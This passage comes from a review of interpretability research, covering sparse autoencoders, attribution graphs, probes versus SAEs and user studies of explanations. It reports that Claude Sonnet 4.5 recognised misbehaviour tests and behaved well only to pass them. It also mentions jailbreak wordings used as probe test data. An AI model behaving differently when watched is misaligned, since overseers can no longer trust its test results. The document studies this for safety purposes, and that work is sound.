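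An average of these scores can make a bad dictionary look good. Smith and colleagues imagine an SAE in which nearly every feature responds to its own pair of words, while a few incomprehensible features do most of the reconstruction. Most labels would be perfect, so the average would be high, but the features active on a typical text would make no sense. Smith and colleagues therefore recommend giving more weight to features that are active more often.

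People also mislabel features, although Ameisen and colleagues found their own labels more reliable than automatic ones. They had labeled features from examples of text, and for two-digit sums they could check each label by plotting the feature's response to every possible problem. They had labeled one feature "the sum ends in 5", which would also cover 7 + 8, but it was actually a feature for "6 + 9". They ask how much worse the errors must be for dozens of slightly different features related to refusing a request, where no such plot exists.

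So human concepts return at the end, when the features are labeled. Someone who reads only the labels is relying on an interpretation of the features, as the eye doctor relies on her interpretation of highlighted pixels, but researchers can at least score the labels.

### Tracing one prompt

An SAE shows which features are active, but not how they lead to the output. To trace this, Ameisen and colleagues used a related network called a cross-layer transcoder. Each layer of a language model has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which processes the information at each token. The transcoder learns to predict the MLPs' outputs using sparse features, each of which can contribute to the predictions for its own layer and all later ones. The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model released in October 2024, had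 30 million features, and an average of 235 were active per token.

Replacing the MLPs with the transcoder gives a "replacement model" made of features that people can inspect, but the copy is imperfect. For a smaller test model with 18 layers, the best replacement predicted the same next token as the original on half of the test prompts, which excluded those easiest for the original to predict. To study a single prompt, the researchers therefore add the missing part of each MLP's output back in as an error term and fix the attention patterns at their values in the original model. The outputs on that prompt then match exactly by construction, so the match doesn't show that the two models reach the output in the same way.

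With the attention patterns and a few other quantities held fixed, each feature's effect on the next is a simple product. If the source feature $s$ has the value $z_s$ and the weight from $s$ to the target feature $t$ is $w_{s\to t}$, then

$$A_{s \to t} = z_s\, w_{s \to t}, \qquad h_t = \sum_s A_{s \to t}$$

where $h_t$ is the total input that determines whether $t$ becomes active. An attribution graph draws these effects as arrows between nodes, which stand for the prompt's tokens, the active features, the error terms and the possible outputs. Even a short prompt can have millions of arrows. Software removes the nodes with little influence on the output, which typically cuts their number by a factor of ten and the share of the behaviour explained by 20%. The researchers then group similar features by hand.

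Lindsey and colleagues introduce the method with an unfinished sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, which Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly completes with "Austin". The model might have worked out that Dallas is in Texas and then recalled the capital of Texas, or it might have memorised the whole association. The graph showed both. Features for Dallas led to features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to promote "Austin", and there was also a direct shortcut.

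A graph describes the replacement model, so the researchers tested the graph on the original model. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened, the features for saying a capital hardly changed, and the model named other state capitals. They then replaced the Texas features with the California features from a similar prompt about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento".

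The swap is convincing because it produced a specific answer that the graph predicted, and because the researchers had fixed their labels and groups before measuring the effects. But it's a coarser test than it looks. Ameisen and colleagues explain that they usually change whole groups of features at once and report the layers where the change has the largest effect, whereas a graph predicts how any one feature will affect any other.

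### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They published the successful cases, which they describe as a biased sample.

Many of the failures come from holding attention fixed. When asked which year the Second World War ended, with the options A (1776), B (1945) and C (1865), the model answers "B". The graph shows that it chose B because a feature had marked B as the correct option. The graph doesn't show how the model recognised 1945 as correct, because that depends on attention. Other failures come from error terms. Ameisen and colleagues gave the model a malware request written in scrambled letters, and it refused. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled text were error terms, so nobody could trace the refusal back to its source. The graphs also omit inactive features by default,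 so they can miss cases where a model gives an answer because one feature has switched another off.

The features also may not correspond to the concepts that people care about. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with the word "during", but found no feature that was active on all of them. The dictionary had split "say 'during'" into narrower features, and larger dictionaries split concepts further. A user who searches the labels for a concept may therefore find many fragments of it, each with a plausible name. A general feature can also fail to activate on cases that more specific features cover, which researchers call feature absorption. For example, a "US cities" feature might not activate on New York or Los Angeles.

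As for accessibility, Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced free software for making graphs of several openly available models and a website for exploring them. This makes the method available to more people but doesn't make the graphs much easier to read. Even after the software removes minor nodes, a graph often has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of arrows, and Lindsey and colleagues warn that their interface takes time to learn. A lay user will see a simplified diagram made by a specialist, who has chosen which parts to show and how to group and name them.

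The graphs are also local explanations, each covering one output token for one prompt. Finding out whether the model reaches "Paris" or "Sacramento" by the same route in other prompts takes separate study. The method leaves the model unchanged, as Kim and colleagues wanted, but someone first has to train a dictionary for the model, which is much more work than collecting 30 pictures.

This work is ahead of many earlier methods on faithfulness, however, because researchers routinely test graphs by changing the original model. Ameisen and colleagues compared the influence that the graphs assigned between pairs of features with the effect of removing the first feature of each pair, and found a rank correlation of 0.72. The agreement was reasonable one layer after a change but became much worse over many layers.

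### A contest with simple probes

Google DeepMind's interpretability team had put a lot of work into SAEs, and in 2025 Smith and colleagues on the team examined what they had gained from it. Nobody has a list of a language model's true features to check an SAE's features against, so they compared SAEs with a simpler method on a practical task that can be described without mentioning interpretability.

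The task was to detect harmful intent in requests to Gemma 2 9B, one of Google's open models. The simpler method was a linear probe, a linear classifier trained on the model's activations for harmful and harmless requests. CAVs come from this kind of classifier, so the comparison was partly between concepts defined by a user's examples and features found without them.

Smith and colleagues trained on 4,046 requests and tested on 3,850 from different datasets, disguised in different ways. Some were harmful requests wrapped in jailbreaks, wordings meant to get round a model's refusals. Others looked harmful but weren't, such as an instruction to repeat a harmful request in capital letters. The researchers expected SAEs to do well here because a classifier limited to a few meaningful features should have less chance to learn accidental patterns in the training data.

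The result was the opposite. They measured the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen harmful request scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. The linear probe reached 1.0 on the training data and 0.999 on the unfamiliar requests. The best single SAE feature couldn't fit even the training data. Classifiers with about 20 features could, but they did distinctly worse than the probe on the unfamiliar requests. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

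The original SAE lost some information when it reconstructed the activations. A linear probe trained on the reconstructed activations scored 0.0018 lower on familiar requests and 0.048 lower on unfamiliar ones. The team gave SAE research lower priority and suggested that the field had over-invested in it.

One experiment on one concept isn't conclusive, and Smith and colleagues wrote that their result alone would not have been enough to change course. "Harmful intent" may be a vague mixture that no small set of features would capture, however good the dictionary. But other researchers were getting similar results. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) ran 113 classification tasks, such as whether a name belongs to a basketball player. They included conditions that should have favoured SAEs, with little data or wrong labels, but on average the SAE classifiers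 still did worse than ordinary logistic regression. Simple baselines also did better than SAEs on AxBench, a benchmark for detecting concepts and steering models towards them. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues recall being "initially tricked by promising results for SAEs", which disappeared once they found a strong enough baseline.

### Known and unknown concepts

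Peng and colleagues accept these results but argue that SAEs should do better when researchers want to discover unknown concepts. In each of the failed tasks, the researchers named the concept in advance and then tried to detect it, produce it or remove it. A linear probe trained for that concept has an advantage, because an SAE's reconstruction can't contain more information than the original activations.

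The position paper's main example is a study of news headlines by Movva, one of its co-authors, and his colleagues. Earlier researchers had picked a property, such as negativity, and tested whether it attracted readers. Movva's team instead trained an SAE on numerical representations of the headlines, selected the features that predicted engagement, and had a language model label them. Each label became a hypothesis that headlines with that feature receive more engagement. The method produced more statistically significant hypotheses than the alternatives, which included asking a language model for ideas, and human raters found them more helpful.

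Peng and colleagues add that an unreliable feature does less damage in this kind of work. Once the researcher has a hypothesis in words, she can mark each headline for the concept directly, without the SAE. If the label was wrong, the test will fail. This is a good answer for hypotheses that the method proposes, but if the dictionary has no feature for what matters, the researcher will never see that hypothesis and has no test that would reveal the omission.

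The distinction between known and unknown concepts also fits some of the evidence badly. Smith and colleagues' one success was discovering a flaw in their data. An SAE feature for question marks was among the best at separating their harmless requests from their harmful ones, which led them to realise that only the harmless set contained questions. They corrected the data, which helped the linear probe as well. Yet Kantamneni and colleagues found similar flaws in datasets without using SAEs, by looking at the texts to which an ordinary probe responded most strongly. A simple baseline can therefore compete with SAEs at discovery too, at least when someone already has two groups of texts to compare.

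Peng and colleagues' paper appeared in the proceedings of the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning. At a workshop there, Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026) argued for nearly the opposite starting point in *Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries*. They consider a model interpretable only if its variables mean the same as the user's, so that "red" in the model covers just the things the user calls red. They also require that the user can predict the model's outputs and reason with the kind of rule it follows. A feature labelled "during" that is active on only some of the relevant prompts would fail the condition on meaning. Specialists can work around this mismatch by grouping features, but a user who takes the label literally can't.

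Researchers also disagree about whether SAE features are the model's own. Smith and colleagues doubt that current SAEs find a true set of concepts, and are unsure whether one exists. A 2025 paper by Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose states its claim in its title, *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*. Work on the problem continues in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (October 2026), which cites both their paper and a study of feature absorption. If two SAEs for the same model contain different features, the labels a user reads depend partly on which SAE she uses.

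## The case for judging explanations by what people can do with them

Researchers who start from the user's concepts disagree with those who start from the model's features about which terms an explanation should use. Others think the right terms depend on what someone wants to do with the explanation, as does every other property people want explanations to have. They think researchers should find the right terms by testing explanations on that use.

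Lipton (2016) made an early argument for this view in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*. He noticed that researchers often called a model interpretable without saying what they meant, and that their reasons for wanting interpretability differed and sometimes conflicted. But all of these reasons implied that standard measures such as accuracy leave out something people care about, because those measures need only the model's predictions and the right answers, not an explanation.

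One of his examples is a model that predicted the risk of dying from pneumonia. It gave a lower risk to patients who also had asthma, which matched the records because doctors had treated those patients more aggressively. The model is fine for forecasting deaths under existing care, and an accuracy figure is enough for that purpose. But if a hospital used it to decide whom to treat first, asthma patients would get less care and the prediction would stop being true. The hospital therefore needs to know that asthma lowers the predicted risk.

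Trust can be an ambiguous goal. If it means confidence that a model is accurate, an accuracy test is enough without an explanation. If it means willingness to hand over decisions, it also matters which cases the model gets wrong. Lipton suggests that people lose nothing by relying on a model that fails only where they fail too, but that a model that fails on cases people find easy still needs supervision. People affected by a decision may instead want to contest it, and Lipton found little published work that would help them.

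He concluded that anyone who offers a post hoc explanation should state its objective and give evidence that it meets that objective. Otherwise researchers may optimise explanations to satisfy people, as when a college hides discrimination by attributing its admissions decisions to "leadership".

In *Interpretable machine learning*, Murdoch, Singh and colleagues (2019) argued that every interpretation should meet standards of predictive and descriptive accuracy, but that its relevance depends on its audience.

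### Three levels of evaluation

Kim held a similar view in the year she and her colleagues introduced TCAV. In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) argue that people need explanations when they can't write down everything they want from a system. For example, a clinical model might aim to control cholesterol without considering whether patients will stick to the treatment. But software that sorts mail by postal code needs no explanation, because people have studied the problem well enough to trust the results.

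Doshi-Velez and Kim complain that researchers mostly relied on "you'll know it when you see it", and propose three levels of evaluation. The most demanding, application-grounded evaluation, has the intended users do the real task. Researchers would test explanations for a diagnostic model by having doctors make diagnoses with them, and would test a system that gives homework hints by checking whether students do better on a later test. Doshi-Velez and Kim also want a comparison with explanations written by people, since a method may help and still be worse than a colleague's advice. In her 2021 tutorial, Kim cites a study in which anaesthetists performed better with a system that predicted low blood oxygen during surgery and showed the contributing factors.

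Human-grounded evaluation still tests explanations on people, but with simpler tasks. Participants might choose the better of two explanations, predict the model's output from an explanation, or say what would have to change for the output to change. They need no special expertise, so researchers can recruit more of them for less money. In one of Kim's examples, participants imagined working for a start-up that sells an animal classifier. They saw its predictions with saliency maps and said whether they would recommend the classifier.

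Functionally-grounded evaluation involves no people. Researchers measure a formal property that stands in for quality, such as how few features an explanation uses. Doshi-Velez and Kim think this is most appropriate after experiments with people have shown that the property helps, although they also allow it for methods that are still immature. In Kim's example, researchers paste the same object into scenes of every type, so the object can't help a model tell a forest from a kitchen, and an explanation that marks it as important is wrong.

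In 2021, Kim advised researchers to run tests like this first, because a method that fails them isn't worth testing on people. That advice fits the earlier paper if proxy tests are used only to rule methods out, since passing one doesn't show that an explanation will help anybody.

By these standards, the original evidence for TCAV is weak at the top level, because the eye doctor gave her opinion of the scores but did not use them to grade photographs.

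Testing every method on every task would be very expensive. Doshi-Velez and Kim suggest collecting results in a large table, with a row for each real task and a column for each method, and using machine learning to find which tasks have similar needs. They guess that these needs will depend on how much time the user has, and perhaps on the user's expertise. A doctor at a bedside and a social media moderator both have to judge a single case quickly, while a scientist may have days to study general patterns in a dataset. If Doshi-Velez and Kim are right, a hospital could choose a method from its results on similar tasks without repeating every experiment.

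Kim asks only that people know enough about a model for their task. In her 2021 slides, she dismisses a common kind of evidence, writing that "'users like the explanation' says nothing". By this standard, explanations are sometimes unnecessary. Kim notes that once someone has defined fairness formally, they may not need interpretability to check it, and that explanations can be a drawback where people might use them to game the system.

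### How often researchers test explanations on people

In *Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods*, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) argue that the field has wrongly developed methods before deciding what they are for. To support this, they had a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, answer 20 yes-or-no questions about 617 papers from three major machine-learning conferences. The papers are described in the text as being from 2023 and 2024, but the appendix includes one conference from 2025.

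In 77% of the papers, the main contribution was a new method. Only 11% contained a formal definition of interpretability or explainability, though about 20% emphasised theory. In 56% of the papers, researchers claimed to have tested faithfulness, and in 11% they claimed to have run a user study.

These figures come from a language model's reading of what researchers claimed. Moshkovitz and colleagues checked 25 of its answers by hand and agreed with 22 (88%). With such a small sample, the true error rate could plausibly be from about 3% to 30%. Errors matter most for rare features, such as user studies. If the model wrongly answered "yes" one time in ten, it would report user studies in about 10% of papers even if there were none. The reported share was between about 9% and 11% at all six conferences, which makes random error less of a worry but doesn't rule out a consistent misreading.

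The sample also only partly fits the argument. Moshkovitz and colleagues mainly criticise post hoc methods, but the language model classed about half of the papers as mainly about models that are interpretable by construction, and only a quarter as mainly about post hoc explanations. Someone who has built an interpretable model may see no need to test its faithfulness, so the 56% is an imperfect measure of how carefully people test post hoc methods.

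Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) report a much lower figure in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*. They found 18,254 papers on explainable AI in the Scopus database, then searched the titles and abstracts for signs of testing with people. They read the 253 papers that matched and excluded 16 as off topic. Of the remaining papers, 128 reported a human study. That is 54% of those 237 papers and 0.7% of all the papers they found.

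The 0.7% figure is probably far too low. The second search looked for words such as "user" or "human" just before words such as "experiment", "test", "evaluation" or "feedback". It did not include "study", so it could miss an abstract that mentioned only a "user study", and nobody read the roughly 18,000 papers it left out. Suh and colleagues reply that even if their figure were ten times too low, only 7% of papers would include tests with people. They also cite three earlier surveys, whose results vary widely.

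| Survey | Papers examined | Tested with people |
|---|---|---|
| Miller and colleagues, 2017 | 23 from one workshop | None |
| Wells and Bednarz, 2021 | 25 on reinforcement learning | 8 of 25 |
| Nauta and colleagues, 2023 | 300 from leading AI conferences | About 1 in 5 |
| Suh and colleagues | 18,254 from a general database | 0.7% |
| Moshkovitz and colleagues | 617 from three machine-learning conferences | 11% |

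Roughly 10% to 20% of explainability papers at the main AI conferences probably include a user study. Moshkovitz and colleagues found about 19% in a smaller check of 2025 papers from one computer-vision and one language-processing conference. They left out conferences on human-computer interaction, where user studies are more common.

A user study isn't necessarily a good test either. Of the 128 papers Suh and colleagues examined, 13 didn't report how many people took part, and some relied on two or three experts. Many researchers asked participants only whether the method was explainable, or compared its explanation with an obviously worse one. Few of these studies would count as application-grounded evaluation.

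### What users of the methods report

Moshkovitz and colleagues also surveyed 43 researchers and practitioners. Nine had used only inherently interpretable models, so the main results cover the other 34. Fifteen (44.1%) said they didn't know how to check the quality of an explanation, and the same number had trouble explaining the results to end users. Eight either hadn't checked whether their explanations were correct or had assumed they were because they matched expectations. More people had chosen a method because it was easy to implement (52.9%) than because rigorous research supported it (29.4%).

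Yet 44.1% of the 34 respondents said the methods had helped significantly, and another 32.4% said moderately. These benefits could be real, since an explanation can lead someone to a bug they then confirm another way. The answers could also reflect the kind of satisfaction that Kim discounts, and the survey can't separate the two. People who liked the methods may also have been more willing to respond, as Moshkovitz and colleagues acknowledge. About 70% of respondents worked in academia, so the results are weak evidence about hospitals or banks.

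Moshkovitz and colleagues give examples of explanations that are correct but useless. A saliency map may highlight a lesion that the radiologist had already found, without helping her diagnose it. A counterfactual explanation identifies a change to the input that would have changed the decision. It can be perfectly faithful to the model, but an applicant can't act on it if the change is to be younger.

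Moshkovitz and colleagues propose a five-point checklist for future papers. Researchers should define the goal precisely, make claims that an experiment could refute, test faithfulness in a way that suits the goal, describe a concrete use, and evaluate the method with people in its intended setting. Although the list is fixed, most of it concerns how to state and test a claim, which leaves the purpose open. The exception is faithfulness, but they allow that someone who only wants to know whether to rely on one output may not need a faithful explanation.

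Moshkovitz and colleagues answer three objections. The first is that existing methods are too flawed to build foundations on and should be replaced. They reply that by foundations they mean clear goals and tests, which new methods will need too. The second is that ad hoc methods bring quicker benefits. They reply that a sound theory could save years of work on dead ends. The third is that deep learning succeeded before anyone had a theory of it, so explanation methods might do the same. Their most persuasive reply is to this objection. Deep learning researchers could see whether predictions were improving, but researchers developing explanations have no comparable signal.

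### The pragmatic turn at Google DeepMind

The Google DeepMind team that had given SAE research lower priority after disappointing results tried to supply such a signal by choosing tasks with measurable outcomes. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Neel Nanda and colleagues (2025) announced that they had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer networks completely. They would work directly on problems that matter for the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), choose those that suited the team's skills, and measure progress on proxy tasks.

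A proxy task is an objective task that stands in for a larger goal. Nanda and colleagues choose one by asking whether success would make them believe they were closer to that goal. They say they failed to do this in 2024, when they judged SAEs mainly by how accurately and sparsely they reconstructed activations. A new design might reduce the error, but nobody knew how small the error had to be before an SAE became useful. No one had shown that the proxy predicted anything people wanted, which is the kind of problem Doshi-Velez and Kim had warned about in 2017.

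Their main example comes from Anthropic. In tests of whether its model Claude Sonnet 4.5 would misbehave, the rate of misbehaviour had fallen to 0%. The model had become better at recognising tests and was behaving well to pass them. Anthropic's researchers found a direction in the activations that represented this awareness, much as a CAV represents "striped". When they subtracted it, the rate rose to about 8%. In a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025), Nanda said that this simple technique had worked better than more complex ones. He and his colleagues recommend "method minimalism", which means trying simple methods such as prompts and probes first, and developing new ones only when those fail.

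This usefulness differs from the kind Doshi-Velez and Kim had in mind. The users are specialists, and they get a better test of a model rather than a better understanding of it. Subtracting a direction explains nothing to a patient or a loan applicant. If a method that offers no explanation does the task best, the pragmatic approach favours it.

In *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, Orgad, Barez and colleagues propose a broader standard, which judges findings by whether they enable concrete decisions or interventions outside interpretability research. These could include a doctor's decisions as well as an engineer's.

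### What a focus on tasks might miss

The main objection is that today's tasks are a poor guide to which discoveries will matter later. One reader of Nanda and colleagues' post commented that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted the uses of their theories, and would have done worse had they considered only plans likely to produce results within ten years. Another replied that nearly all progress comes from small improvements. Leo Gao's *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* defends the goal of understanding networks completely. Gao points to progress in finding simpler circuits that rigorously match what a model computes, and argues that such understanding makes it much easier to work out what is going on.

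*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a forum post, predicts that if a field rewards both understanding and scores on tasks, it will end up rewarding only the scores, because they are easier to see. This is plausible, but the history of SAEs is partly a counterexample, since the team spent months improving a score that wasn't tied to any task.

In some cases, understanding came first and practical gains followed. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, a Stanford blog post, mentions a 2013 attribution method that helped its inventors find a leading image classifier. It also describes how the discovery of "induction heads", components that help language models continue repeated patterns, led to better designs for another type of model. These successes suggest that a short deadline for practical results would have cut off some valuable work, though they don't show how many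 discoveries led nowhere.

The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. Nanda and colleagues don't want ambitious work to stop, and they accept curiosity-driven research if it has a time limit and ends with a test on a proxy task. *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability*, a response to both posts, agrees with the pragmatic side that research has to be grounded in real behaviour and data, but argues that each side misses something. Much of the remaining disagreement is about how long researchers should wait before asking for a practical result.

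Success on a task can also hide a fault in how the model succeeded. In *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue that interpretability could detect faulty mechanisms behind a model's outputs and predict problems before they occur, but only if its claims are falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. The Claude Sonnet 4.5 case supports them, because the ordinary tests gave a perfect result and researchers had to change the model's activations to show that the result was misleading. But the change only partly removed the model's awareness of being tested, so the 8% isn't necessarily the rate at which it would misbehave in real use. Estimating that rate would probably require a better understanding of how the model recognises a test, which is the kind of understanding Gao wants.

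## Can people without machine-learning training use the explanations?

Kim wanted explanations that lay people could use, and only tests on people can show whether a method provides them. These tests can measure whether people like an explanation, or whether it helps them predict what the model will do, notice its errors, or make better decisions. An explanation can do well on one measure and badly on another. For example, a loan officer might like explanations that lead him to approve more bad loans.

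The largest experiments date from 2018 to 2022 and used models much simpler than today's language models. Later studies are smaller or narrower, but they give little reason to overturn the earlier results.

### What people say they want

*Invisible Users* (Jin, Fan and colleagues, 2023) describes a study in which 32 lay people imagined using AI to estimate the price of their house, check their risk of diabetes, decide whether to buy a self-driving car, or prepare for a biology exam. The researchers showed them cards with different forms of explanation. For each purpose an explanation might serve, such as detecting bias, participants chose and ranked the cards they would want.

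Participants found similar past cases natural as explanations, because people often decide by comparing cases, and they could follow simple if-then rules. They had trouble with charts that showed how two features interact and with decision trees, which designers of inherently interpretable models often use as an example of a model anyone can read. Some participants also mistook an example that was typical of its class for one chosen because it resembled their own case.

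In Jin and colleagues' study, the explanations people wanted depended on the situation. People who agreed with the AI often saw no need for an explanation, while those who hoped to change a result asked about features they could control. These preferences can help a designer choose what to build, but the researchers did not measure how well people performed with the explanations they chose.

### Predicting what the model will do

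A person who understands how a model works should be able to predict its answers on new cases. Colin, Fel and colleagues (2022), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, turned this into a score. Let $f(x)$ be the model's answer for picture $x$, $\psi^{(K)}(x)$ the guess of a person who has studied $K$ examples with explanations, and $\psi^{(0)}(x)$ the guess of a person who has studied the same examples without them. The usefulness of the explanations is

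$$\text{Utility-}K = \frac{P\big(\psi^{(K)}(x) = f(x)\big)}{P\big(\psi^{(0)}(x) = f(x)\big)}$$

A value above 1 means the explanations helped. The formula compares a person's guesses with the model's answers, not the true ones, so the person gets credit for correctly predicting a model's mistake.

The researchers tested 1,150 online workers on three pairs of classes and analysed the results of the 723 who passed their checks. In each of three rounds, each worker studied five pictures with the model's answers, then predicted its answers for seven new ones. Nobody saw explanations during the tests, because a map that revealed the model's answer would have made the task trivial.

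The first model distinguished huskies from wolves but relied on the background, such as snow or grass. The second sorted leaves from two plant families that are hard to tell apart by shape. The third often confused kit foxes with red foxes. The researchers chose the animal pictures to make each model wrong on half of them, so recognizing the animals did not help people predict its answers. The table gives the average percentage of correct predictions over the three tests.

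| Shown while studying | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Kit fox or red fox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's answers only | 62 | 75 | 60 |
| Plain saliency map | 66 | 85 | 60 |
| SmoothGrad, a less noisy saliency map | 74 | 85 | 56 |
| Grad-CAM, a map of broad regions | 82 | 83 | 54 |

Explanations clearly helped people notice that the husky and wolf model was using the background. They helped less with the leaves, and none of the six methods helped significantly with the foxes. The best method also changed with the task. Grad-CAM was far ahead for huskies and wolves, but its advantage for the leaves was not statistically significant.

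These results are more favourable to saliency maps than the TCAV group's test with 50 workers, but they don't contradict it. A map can show that a model uses snow to classify an image, but it is less helpful when both classes depend on the same part of the animal. Highlighting a fox's ears, for example, doesn't show whether their width or pointed shape mattered. Colin and colleagues found that maps were less useful when the highlighted regions of the two classes looked more alike.

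The failure of saliency maps is not evidence that concept-based explanations work, although these seem better suited to the task because they could name the property as well as the place. The same paper cites an earlier experiment on artificial images in which people tried to identify the features that biased a model. Neither concept-based nor counterfactual explanations helped them do better than people who had no explanation, though one experiment can't rule out a benefit.

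Colin and colleagues also compared usefulness with a common measure of faithfulness, which removes the pixels a map ranks highest and records how far the class score falls. Methods that did well on this measure were no more useful to people, and may have been slightly less so. This could mean that a faithful map can still be hard to learn from, or that the measure is poor, since its result depends on what replaces the removed pixels.

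The more recent *SketchXplain* (Zhang, Michelessa and colleagues, 2026) produces a line sketch that emphasises details such as a raised eyebrow or a wrinkled nose, to show what matters within the highlighted region. In one study, 176 online participants saw photographs, saliency maps and several kinds of drawing of people's faces, each for a fraction of a second, and reported which emotion they saw and which facial movements conveyed it. At 33 milliseconds, participants matched the model's label more often with the sketches than with the photographs. At longer exposures, they recalled more of the relevant facial movements from the sketches than from the other explanations. In a separate study, ten lay people found the sketches helpful for judging skin lesions, though some needed time to make sense of the lines.

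This shows that people can read the sketches quickly, which is only part of the accessibility Kim wanted. Zhang and colleagues asked participants what emotion a picture conveyed, not what the model would predict for another face, and they did not test whether sketches help people catch the model's errors. For faces, the software adjusts the lines partly to make the sketch match the label the model has chosen. If the model mistakes an angry face for a happy one, the sketch may look happier than the photograph and make the mistake more convincing.

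### Noticing when the model is wrong

Explanations could do the most good by helping people catch errors, because an unnoticed error may do harm. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, which reports four experiments with 3,800 lay participants in total. Participants estimated the prices of flats on New York's Upper West Side with the help of a model.

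The model was a linear regression, which multiplies each feature of a flat by a fixed weight and adds up the results to predict the price. Some participants saw these weights, while others saw only the predicted price. The model used either two features (floor area and number of bathrooms) or eight. The researchers chose flats for which the two versions nearly always gave the same rounded prediction, so differences in behaviour had to come from the way the model was presented. Faithfulness was not a concern, because participants who saw the weights saw the model's entire calculation.

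In the first experiment, 998 people guessed what the model would predict for a flat's price, then saw its prediction and gave their own estimate. Another 252 estimated the prices without a model. People who saw the workings of the two-feature model were best at guessing its predictions. They also reported slightly more confidence in their model than people who saw only the eight-feature model's outputs, but they followed its predictions no more closely. For ordinary flats, the model was more accurate than its users, so following it more closely would have improved their estimates.

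The last flat was invented and had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms, so its price was much too high. People who could see this amount on the screen stayed closer to the model's price than people who saw no workings, even though seeing it should have helped them spot the problem. A second experiment, with prices closer to the US average, had the same result.

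The researchers suspected that the extra numbers distracted people from the flat's unusual layout. When they showed some participants a message pointing out the layout, the disadvantage of seeing the model's workings essentially disappeared. In another experiment, participants estimated every price before they first saw the model, and those who then saw its workings corrected its mistakes better than in the first two experiments. Warning people, or asking them for their own estimates first, may therefore prevent this kind of mistake better than explaining the model in more detail.

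People with the right training might do better. Kaur, Nori and colleagues (*Interpreting Interpretability*, 2020) watched 11 data scientists each use one of two popular tools on a model that predicted who earned more than $50,000 a year. One tool displays an additive model, which is interpretable by design because it adds up a separate curve for each feature. The other, SHAP, is a post hoc method that uses Shapley values to divide the credit for a prediction among the features.

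The researchers had planted errors in the data. For example, they changed the age of a tenth of the high earners to 38, which made the predicted income jump at that age. Four of the 11 participants noticed this. Only one noticed that the data listed the same kind of government job under three different names. Ten realised that a model trained on data from 1994 might not work well today, though they could have worked that out without a tool.

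Few of the 197 data scientists in a follow-up survey could accurately describe what the tools' charts showed. Many leaned towards using a model even when the researchers had replaced its explanations with nonsense, although more experienced people did so less often. Kaur and colleagues conclude that data scientists trust these tools too much, partly because the tools are publicly available and produce charts. Everyone had one of the tools, so the study can't show whether they would have found more or fewer errors without it. But it does show that people trained in machine learning can misread explanations, so when lay users misread one, a lack of technical knowledge isn't necessarily the reason.

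### Making better decisions

Doctors are lay users in Kim's sense, and their decisions are an obvious place to test explanations. In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* (Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues, 2025), nine sonographers and one trainee obstetrician estimated the age of a fetus from ultrasound images. The model explained its estimates by comparing parts of an image with parts of images from its training data. A clinician might similarly reason that a fetus looks like others she has seen at 30 weeks.

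Each clinician judged 65 images alone, 65 with the model's prediction, and 65 with both the prediction and an explanation. Their average error was 23.5 days alone and 15.7 days with the prediction. Adding the explanation reduced it to 14.3 days, but this further improvement was not statistically significant. The model's own average error was 9.4 days. As with the flats, people would have been more accurate on average if they had accepted the model's answers.

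Always accepting the model's predictions is still a poor rule, because part of a clinician's job is to catch the cases where the model is badly wrong. The researchers therefore counted how often clinicians relied on the model appropriately, meaning that they followed it when it was more accurate than they were and ignored it when it was less accurate. Clinicians did this for 65.8% of images with predictions alone and 69.2% with explanations, again not a significant difference.

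The effect of explanations varied widely between people, which the averages don't show. With explanations, one clinician's agreement with the model rose from 49% to 98%, while another's fell from 97% to 69%. Some made larger errors with explanations than without. Neither age nor experience predicted who would benefit, but those who later said the explanations had helped were generally the ones who had improved.

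Clinicians became slightly more confident in their own estimates when they had explanations, but did not trust the model more. If anything, they trusted it less, and after the study they were less comfortable about using such a tool at work. In his thesis, *Towards useful interpretability for medical imaging*, Nicolson (2024) concludes that an explanation can reduce trust and performance if it doesn't match the user's reasoning. The later article presents this as a hypothesis, which is more appropriate because the fall in trust was not statistically significant.

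With only ten clinicians, the study can't show that explanations have no effect. The researchers compared average errors using a test meant for separate groups, though the same ten people took part each time, and this makes a small improvement harder to detect. Everyone saw the explanations last, so part of any improvement could have come from practice. Clinicians don't normally estimate age by eye from a single image, so they may have deferred to the model more than they would in their usual work.

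Other clinical results are mixed. Nicolson and colleagues cite a study of X-rays in which explanations helped people who weren't specialists in the task but did not significantly help those who were. In a study of antidepressants, explanations of wrong recommendations led clinicians to choose worse treatments. In a third study, of prescribing, how useful doctors found the explanations did not match how much the explanations influenced them. Asking people whether an explanation helped is therefore unreliable, although it worked with the sonographers.

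In 11 of the 57 studies covered by the scoping review *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, clinicians' trust matched the system's competence. In one of these, clinicians with explanations were better at accepting correct recommendations and rejecting incorrect ones. But in three of the 11, clinicians sometimes relied on the system too much or looked for confirmation of what they already believed, particularly when an explanation was very reassuring or they were short of time.

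### Simple explanations and complete ones

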